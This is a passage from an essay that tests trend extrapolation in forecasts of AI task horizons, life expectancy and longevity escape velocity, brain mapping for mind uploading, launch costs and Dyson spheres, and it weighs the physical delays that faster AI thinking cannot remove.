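Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That cannot explain the factors of 33 and 41, because each factor compares a company's own models with estimates for the same models. Such a lead might explain part of a larger gap Naam reports, between the best models anywhere on 1 September and the work done at the two companies.

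The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or essential information is missing. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour would have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed 80% of the time overall. By METR's formula, its 80% horizon would fall from one hour to five minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only to about six hours. A small share of impossible tasks could therefore produce much of Naam's gap, but how much depends on how common they are at each company.

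METR had warned against reading its horizons as a measure of ordinary work. Its human times come from people new to the task, like a recently hired employee, and someone who knows the project would be faster. AI also does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Naam's comparison quantifies this difference, which many forecasters had left out.

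The November update tried to measure some of the missing abilities. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the models are improving. METR rated Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best models were clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend.

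Other evidence suggests the same. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

A plausible cause of the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research project, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR's main tasks are checkable too, so they resemble the work that developers can most easily train AI to do.

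AI can therefore be ahead of a forecast on one measure and behind it on another. Naam finds that *AI 2027* overstated, by more than a hundredfold, the length of real tasks that AI can complete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than the same scenario predicted. Both can be true if AI saves researchers a lot of time on short tasks that people choose and check.

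### How the forecasts turned out

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, used extrapolation to forecast AI progress in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He expected models to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and at least one model to match human experts across many industries before the end of that year.

Schrittwieser's first forecast came true early on METR's usual measure, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at the time of the forecast, so eight hours was 1.8 doublings away. That would have taken until August 2026 at the seven-month pace, or until March at a four-month pace. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, although its error range extended below that. But Schrittwieser wrote of models working for a full day, and few employers would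 be satisfied with a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was little more than an hour.

Schrittwieser's second forecast, like the first, predicted test results well but was less informative about the work the test was meant to represent. It was based on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI's work with that of experts in 44 occupations. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in about 71% of comparisons, so on that test the forecast came true a year early. But Hong's results at Epoch AI show that success on prepared tasks does not guarantee success at a particular job.

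In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, after Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A working week is about 40 hours, so METR's November figure is near the top of her range.

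Cotra had adjusted the long-run trend upwards because growth seemed to have sped up. The result of an extrapolation depends heavily on that choice. Starting from the 5.3 hours of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, METR's revised trends give the following horizons for November 2026:

| Trend used | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 90 hours |

The forecast based on the trend since 2023 came closest to the reported working week, but nobody could have known in advance that it would. All three forecasts correctly predicted rapid growth, but after only one year the longest was almost five times the shortest. The rule that a trend will continue for as long as it already has is just as sensitive to the choice of starting date.

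In the broadest review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, made the largest errors. AI experts were closer but still expected too little progress, while heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

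For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they were earning $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most but still underestimated progress in mathematics. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The score cannot exceed 100%, so it must now level off even if AI's mathematical ability keeps growing.

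Todd's review is good evidence against assuming, without a specific reason, that an AI trend will soon slow. The revenue figures are especially useful because customers pay for work they value, not for benchmark scores. But most of the predictions concern the same boom over the same 18 months, so they are not independent tests of extrapolation. During a boom, people who expect growth to continue will usually score better than people who expect it to stop, whether or not either group can tell when it will end.

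## Whether there are trends to extrapolate for longer lives, mind uploading and space settlement

AI forecasters have several measured trends to extrapolate, even if they disagree about what the trends mean. Forecasters of longer lives, mind uploading and space settlement have less to extrapolate from. Life expectancy has been carefully recorded for a long time, but it has risen roughly in a straight line, not exponentially. For mind uploading, researchers have mapped only a few complete brains, all tiny. For space settlement, nobody yet lives in space without supplies from Earth.

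### 160 years of rising life expectancy

Life expectancy at birth usually means the average age at which people would die if this year's death rates at every age never changed. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that the highest life expectancy for women in any country had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. They argued that when life expectancy in a single country seems to level off, the country is usually just finishing a period of catching up with the leading countries or falling behind them.

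Experts had repeatedly predicted limits on life expectancy that turned out to be too low. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* gives the example of Louis Dublin, who in 1928 put the maximum at just under 65, a level New Zealand had already passed. On average, life expectancy passed the predicted limits within five years. Oeppen still thought there must be a limit, but told the Los Angeles Times that "we're nowhere near it".

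Record life expectancy has kept rising. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*, report an increase from 46 years for Swedish women in 1840 to 87 for Japanese women in 2017. If the record kept rising by three months a year, it would reach 100 around 2069. Three months was a 0.5% gain in 1840 but only a 0.3% gain in 2017, so percentage growth has slowed.

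Record life expectancy has also not risen in a straight line. When the demographers Jacques Vallin and France Meslé removed unreliable early data, they found that the record rose by 0.32 years per year between 1885 and 1960 and by 0.23 since. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* attributes the slowdown to a shift in medical progress from fighting infectious diseases, which produced most of the earlier gains, to treating heart disease, which produced most of the later ones.

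### Evidence of a slowdown

In 1990 the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky predicted that life expectancy, for men and women combined, was highly unlikely to exceed 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested this prediction against data from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the countries with the longest-lived populations. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains in life expectancy had slowed in almost all of these places, though not in South Korea or Hong Kong.

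The two sides disagree widely about how many of today's children will reach 100. Vaupel and his co-authors wrote that most children born since about 2000 in long-lived countries would do so if death rates kept falling for a century as they had in the past. Olshansky's team calculated that even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 would reach 100 if death rates never improved from that year's levels. According to the abstract in Medical Brief, though, the team also doubted that survival to 100 would ever exceed 15% for women and 5% for men unless medicine could markedly slow ageing itself.

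Reducing death rates in old age adds little to average life expectancy. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* quotes the team's finding that old-age death rates fell by 30.2% over the study's three decades. The same decline over the next three decades would raise life expectancy by only 2.5 years, compared with about 7.5 years if the earlier linear trend had continued.

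*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) examines life expectancy by year of birth. In the countries with the highest life expectancy, it rose by an average of 0.46 years per birth year for people born between 1900 and 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Using six forecasting methods, the paper predicts gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, a slowdown of 37–52%, and does not expect those born in any of these years to live to 100 on average.

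Most of this slowdown has already happened. In Switzerland, 54% of it comes from children under five, whose death rates can't fall much further. If one baby in ten dies and the survivors live to 70 on average, saving every baby adds seven years to life expectancy. If three babies in 1,000 die and the survivors live to 85, saving them all adds three months.

To check whether their methods were too pessimistic, Andrade and his co-authors applied them to people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. Some methods forecast too little progress, but for the record-holding countries the errors were too small to explain the whole slowdown. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as expected, Switzerland's yearly gain in life expectancy would rise only from 0.2 to 0.32 years, still below the 0.52 years for the earlier generations.

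A slowdown in life expectancy gains does not prove that people are close to a biological limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) examined 450 regions of Western Europe. In the 1990s and early 2000s, men gained about 100 days of life expectancy a year and women about 72. By 2018–2019, men were gaining 55 days a year and women 35. However, in the longest-lived tenth of regions, men still gained 77 days a year in the 2010s, down from 90 in the 1990s, and women gained 44, down from 60. The paper emphasises how stable these leading regions have been, although women's gains there fell by more than a quarter. The general slowdown is closely tied to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, well below any plausible biological limit.

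### Why the average can rise without longer maximum lifespans

Suppose half of a population dies at 40 and the other half at 90, so the average age at death is 65. If everyone instead lives to 90, the average rises by 25 years, but nobody lives longer than the oldest people did before. Much of the historical rise in life expectancy happened this way, especially before 1950, when fewer deaths among children and young adults drove most of the gains.

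The age of the world's oldest person has also risen, by about six weeks a year, half as fast as record life expectancy. Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at the age of 122, and nobody is known to have lived longer. Researchers disagree about how surprising it is that her record has lasted. One estimate put the chance that someone would break it by 2017 at 20%, and another put it at 75%.

Death rates at extreme ages suggest why records are so rare. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Human mortality at extreme age*, found that the risk of dying stops rising after about 108. They consider an absolute limit below 130 implausible. But the risk levels off at around 50% a year, so the chance of surviving another n years is

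(1/2)^n

A person aged 110 therefore has about one chance in 4,000 of reaching 122, one in a million of reaching 130, and one in a trillion of reaching 150. Doubling the number of people who reach 110 raises the expected record by only one year. Under this pattern, lifespans of several centuries would remain practically impossible however many people reached 110, unless medicine lowered the yearly risk of death.

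### Kurzweil and longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil forecasts "longevity escape velocity", which a person reaches when medical progress adds at least a year to their remaining life for every year that passes. The ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey was already promoting the idea in *Escape Velocity* (2004). In 2024 Kurzweil said that by 2029 diligent people would get back a full year for each year that passes, and more than a year after that. He answered "Absolutely" when asked whether anyone in the audience would live to 500.

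His earlier forecast on the subject failed. *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts that in 2009 he claimed technology could rejuvenate him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. He turned 76 in 2024, and no such treatment was available. Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026) now gives his date for escape velocity as 2032, three years later than the date he gave in 2024. He told Jefferson Public Radio (2025) that he doesn't "guarantee immortality," since people could still die in other ways.

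Extending the trend in life expectancy would never produce escape velocity, because that requires a gain of twelve months a year and the trend is a constant gain of three. Kurzweil puts the current gain at about four months a year, according to TubeGraph's summary of an interview. Bonnet's European averages show a gain of less than two months a year even before the pandemic.

Death rates show how large the change would have to be. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years of age, a pattern of exponential increase that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. The risk at age x is therefore about

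μ(x) = A × 2^(x/8)

where A is a constant. Each birthday raises the risk by about 9%. To cancel this out, medicine would have to lower death rates at every age by about 8.3% a year. Among 85-year-old Swedish women, the yearly risk fell from 17% in 1950 to 7% in 2018, an average fall of 1.3% a year. Progress would have to become more than six times as fast and stay that fast.

Kurzweil expects this because of AI. He told Science Friday that people had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins, while the AI system AlphaFold 2 had covered 200 million, and that simulated biology would lead to new medicines. Fight Aging! argues that past gains came from treating the diseases of old age one by one, whereas a new industry is trying to treat the causes of ageing, so its results could be much better. Either development might break the old trend, but neither has yet changed how long people live.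 Fight Aging! acknowledges that none of the new therapies has reached patients on a large scale.

### From a worm's brain to a human one

Mind uploading would require a detailed record of a particular brain. The best available trend is in connectomics, the mapping of neurons and the connections between them. Researchers cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next.

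| Year published | Tissue mapped | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Whole nervous system of a roundworm | 302 |
| 2023 | Whole brain of a fruit fly larva | 3,016 |
| 2024 | Whole brain of an adult fruit fly | 139,255 |
| 2025 | One cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain | About 84,000 |

The number of neurons in the largest complete map grew 461-fold in the 38 years between the worm map and the adult fly map, doubling every 4.3 years on average. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 620,000 times as many as the fly's. Reaching that number would take another 19.2 doublings, so a complete human map would arrive in about 2107 if the trend continued.

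That date depends almost entirely on which maps the forecaster compares. The two fly maps came out about 19 months apart, and the second had 46 times as many neurons. At that pace, a human map would arrive in 2030. The mouse tissue does not fit either line because it was only about a five-hundredth of a mouse brain. Three whole brains are too few to establish a trend, especially because researchers chose the animals partly for convenience.

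Storage would be a problem too. Researchers at Google and Harvard mapped about one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue in 2024 and needed 1.4 petabytes for the images. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so at the same resolution its images would fill 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives.

A wiring map also leaves out much of what a brain does. The neurobiologist Michael Hendricks told Becker that connections differ in many ways, and that a neuron's behaviour depends on which of its genes are active and on the channels in its membrane. Chemicals that spread through the brain also change how whole groups of neurons respond. Images of dead tissue capture little of this. Thirty years after biologists mapped the roundworm's 302 neurons, they still could not predict all its behaviour from the map. Still, a simple computer model that Philip Shiu and colleagues built from the fly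 map in 2024 correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding.

Nobody knows how much of the missing detail an upload would need. According to Becker, a 2008 study that Bostrom co-wrote found that simulating a brain could easily take ten million times as much computing power as Kurzweil's highest estimate. A factor of ten million is about 23 doublings, or 46 years at one doubling every two years.

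Connectomics also requires a dead brain. Kurzweil wants to record living ones, but the scanners that can do so have hardly improved. He now admits that links between brains and computers are behind his schedule because of safety concerns, but suggests that engineers could test them on simulated brains. Becker objects that building the simulation would require the same scans it is supposed to make possible.

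Kurzweil expects tiny robots to do the scanning, but there is even less of a trend in developing such robots. In 1986, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build almost anything, but he had no working example. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, argued that a machine cannot make molecules react as intended merely by pushing them together. Fraser Stoddart, who won a Nobel prize for building molecular machines, told Becker that extrapolating from cars and bicycles to molecules "just makes no sense". He expects molecular machines to become useful in medicine, but not in the form Drexler imagined.

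### The cost of reaching orbit

For space settlement, the best-measured trend is the cost of launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, has compared rockets in 2021 dollars:

| Rocket | First flight | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | 1967 | $5,400 |
| Space Shuttle | 1981 | $65,400 |
| Falcon 9 | 2010 | $2,600 |
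| Falcon Heavy | 2018 | $1,500 |

Launch costs halved about every seven years between the Shuttle and Falcon Heavy, but only every 28 years between Saturn V and Falcon Heavy. The Shuttle was unusually expensive, so starting the trend there makes later progress look faster.

The cost of reaching orbit also has a lower limit. A kilogram in low orbit has gained about 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, which would cost around a dollar as electricity. A rocket needs far more energy because it must also lift its own fuel. SpaceX's Starship, designed to be fully reusable, carries about 50 kilograms of methane and oxygen for each kilogram of cargo, which costs roughly $10–20 at ordinary prices. If that were the only cost, launches could become about 100 times cheaper than on Falcon Heavy. If costs halved every seven years, they would reach that level in the 2060s, and any further reduction would need a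 different way of reaching space.

Going beyond low orbit costs much more. Clark (2026) estimates in *Import AI 480* that Starship could deliver 12 to 41 tonnes to the Moon for $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion at list prices, or more than $100,000 per kilogram. He presents this as cheap because researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center have argued that such a cargo could start a self-sustaining industry. Robots would first make simple materials, such as crude metals and ceramics, and use them to build better machines. After about six generations, they would make their own electronics. The NASA researchers thought this would take a few decades. Their estimate comes from an engineering plan, since nobody has built even the first generation.

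Cheaper launches do not show that space settlement is approaching. About three people lived in orbit at the end of 2000. About ten do now, and they depend on regular deliveries from Earth. If the number of people in orbit kept growing at the same rate, it would reach a million in around 250 years.

### How long it would take to surround the Sun

Some forecasters expect AI to make such trends irrelevant. Cotra predicts that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will probably have spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, or machines that build things molecule by molecule, a year or two after it starts inventing new technology. Others also predict a Dyson sphere, a set of solar collectors surrounding the Sun.

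Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But forecasters have thought much harder about how capable AI will become than about how difficult technologies such as mind uploading are to build. Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state what they assume about the AI (for example, that each AI worker matches a human remote worker and runs on one H100 chip), and estimate how long that AI would need to build it. An estimate for human-level AI would be useful even if later systems were far more capable, because they could build anything that human-level AI could.

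Such calculations have succeeded before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also showed that spaceflight was possible but not when it would happen.

Epoch AI gives no date for a Dyson sphere, but the main engineering study it cites, *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), describes one way to build it. Robots would take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. IFLScience's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm* quotes the energy required as 1.8 × 10^30 joules. Humanity would take about three billion years to produce that much at its present rate, but the Sun emits it in 80 minutes. The robots would therefore start with a few collectors and use the energy from those to make more.

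Kurzgesagt puts the number of doublings needed at about 60, so the result depends on how long each one takes:

| Doubling time | Time for 60 doublings |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2.3 years |
| One month | 5 years |
| Six months | 30 years |
| One year | 60 years |
| 3.1 years, as for solar capacity on Earth from 2017 to 2025 | 186 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate about three decades. Faster estimates assume that robots do all the work. Epoch AI cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that such an economy could double in weeks. But Binder's calculation is for Earth, and nobody has yet measured even one doubling of a factory in space.

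### Delays that faster thinking cannot remove

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in just a few years. If that happened, forecasts of longer lives and space settlement based on past trends in life expectancy and launch costs would be far too late. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests a good way to state the disagreement about this speed-up. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology. How many years of progress, at the old pace, would then happen in each calendar year?

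The answer depends on how much of their time goes into waiting for experiments, deliveries and construction. If that share is w, and AI does the rest f times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (w + (1 − w)/f)

If thinking were 100 times as fast, a project that spends half its time waiting would finish only twice as fast. One that spends 10% of its time waiting would finish nine times as fast. To fit a century of progress into four years, waiting could take up no more than 4% of that century, even if thinking took no time. AI could also reduce the waiting by running many experiments at once or directing robots that build around the clock, but some steps have to happen in order.

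Moderna, for example, finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Nearly all of that time went into testing and manufacturing, and even this was very fast for a vaccine. The trials could be short because many unvaccinated participants caught the virus within months.

Ageing takes longer to observe. Suppose a drug that completely stops ageing were tested on 10,000 people aged 80, who have a 5% risk of dying in the first year. The risk would stay at 5% for the half who received the drug and rise by 9% a year for the other half. After two years, about 488 treated and 509 untreated people would have died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After five years, the deaths would be about 1,131 and 1,329, a convincing difference. A trial with ten times as many people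 could give a clear answer in about three years, and a drug that reversed ageing would show its effect sooner. But trials lasting a few years could not show whether the benefit continued for decades or whether the drug caused harm later. Some people would take the drug without waiting, at their own risk.

Kurzweil's forecast of escape velocity by 2032 would therefore require researchers to find treatments that work at least as well as this imaginary drug, test them and make them widely available within six years.

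Construction and transport impose delays too. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, criticises forecasters for treating the physical world like a chessboard, on which the more intelligent player always wins. Moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however intelligent the planner. Binder's figure of weeks suggests that Kaveh may overestimate the delay once robots are abundant, but somebody must first build them. With present rockets, engineers can do little to shorten the wait between Mars missions, because Earth and Mars line up for an efficient journey only once every 26 months. A team that needs to learn from each landing before designing the next would get four or five attempts per decade.

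Computer models could replace some of this waiting if they were accurate enough. AlphaFold could predict protein shapes partly because it was trained on structures that researchers had spent decades working out in laboratories. No comparable data exist on people who have taken anti-ageing treatments for thirty years, and collecting them will take thirty years.
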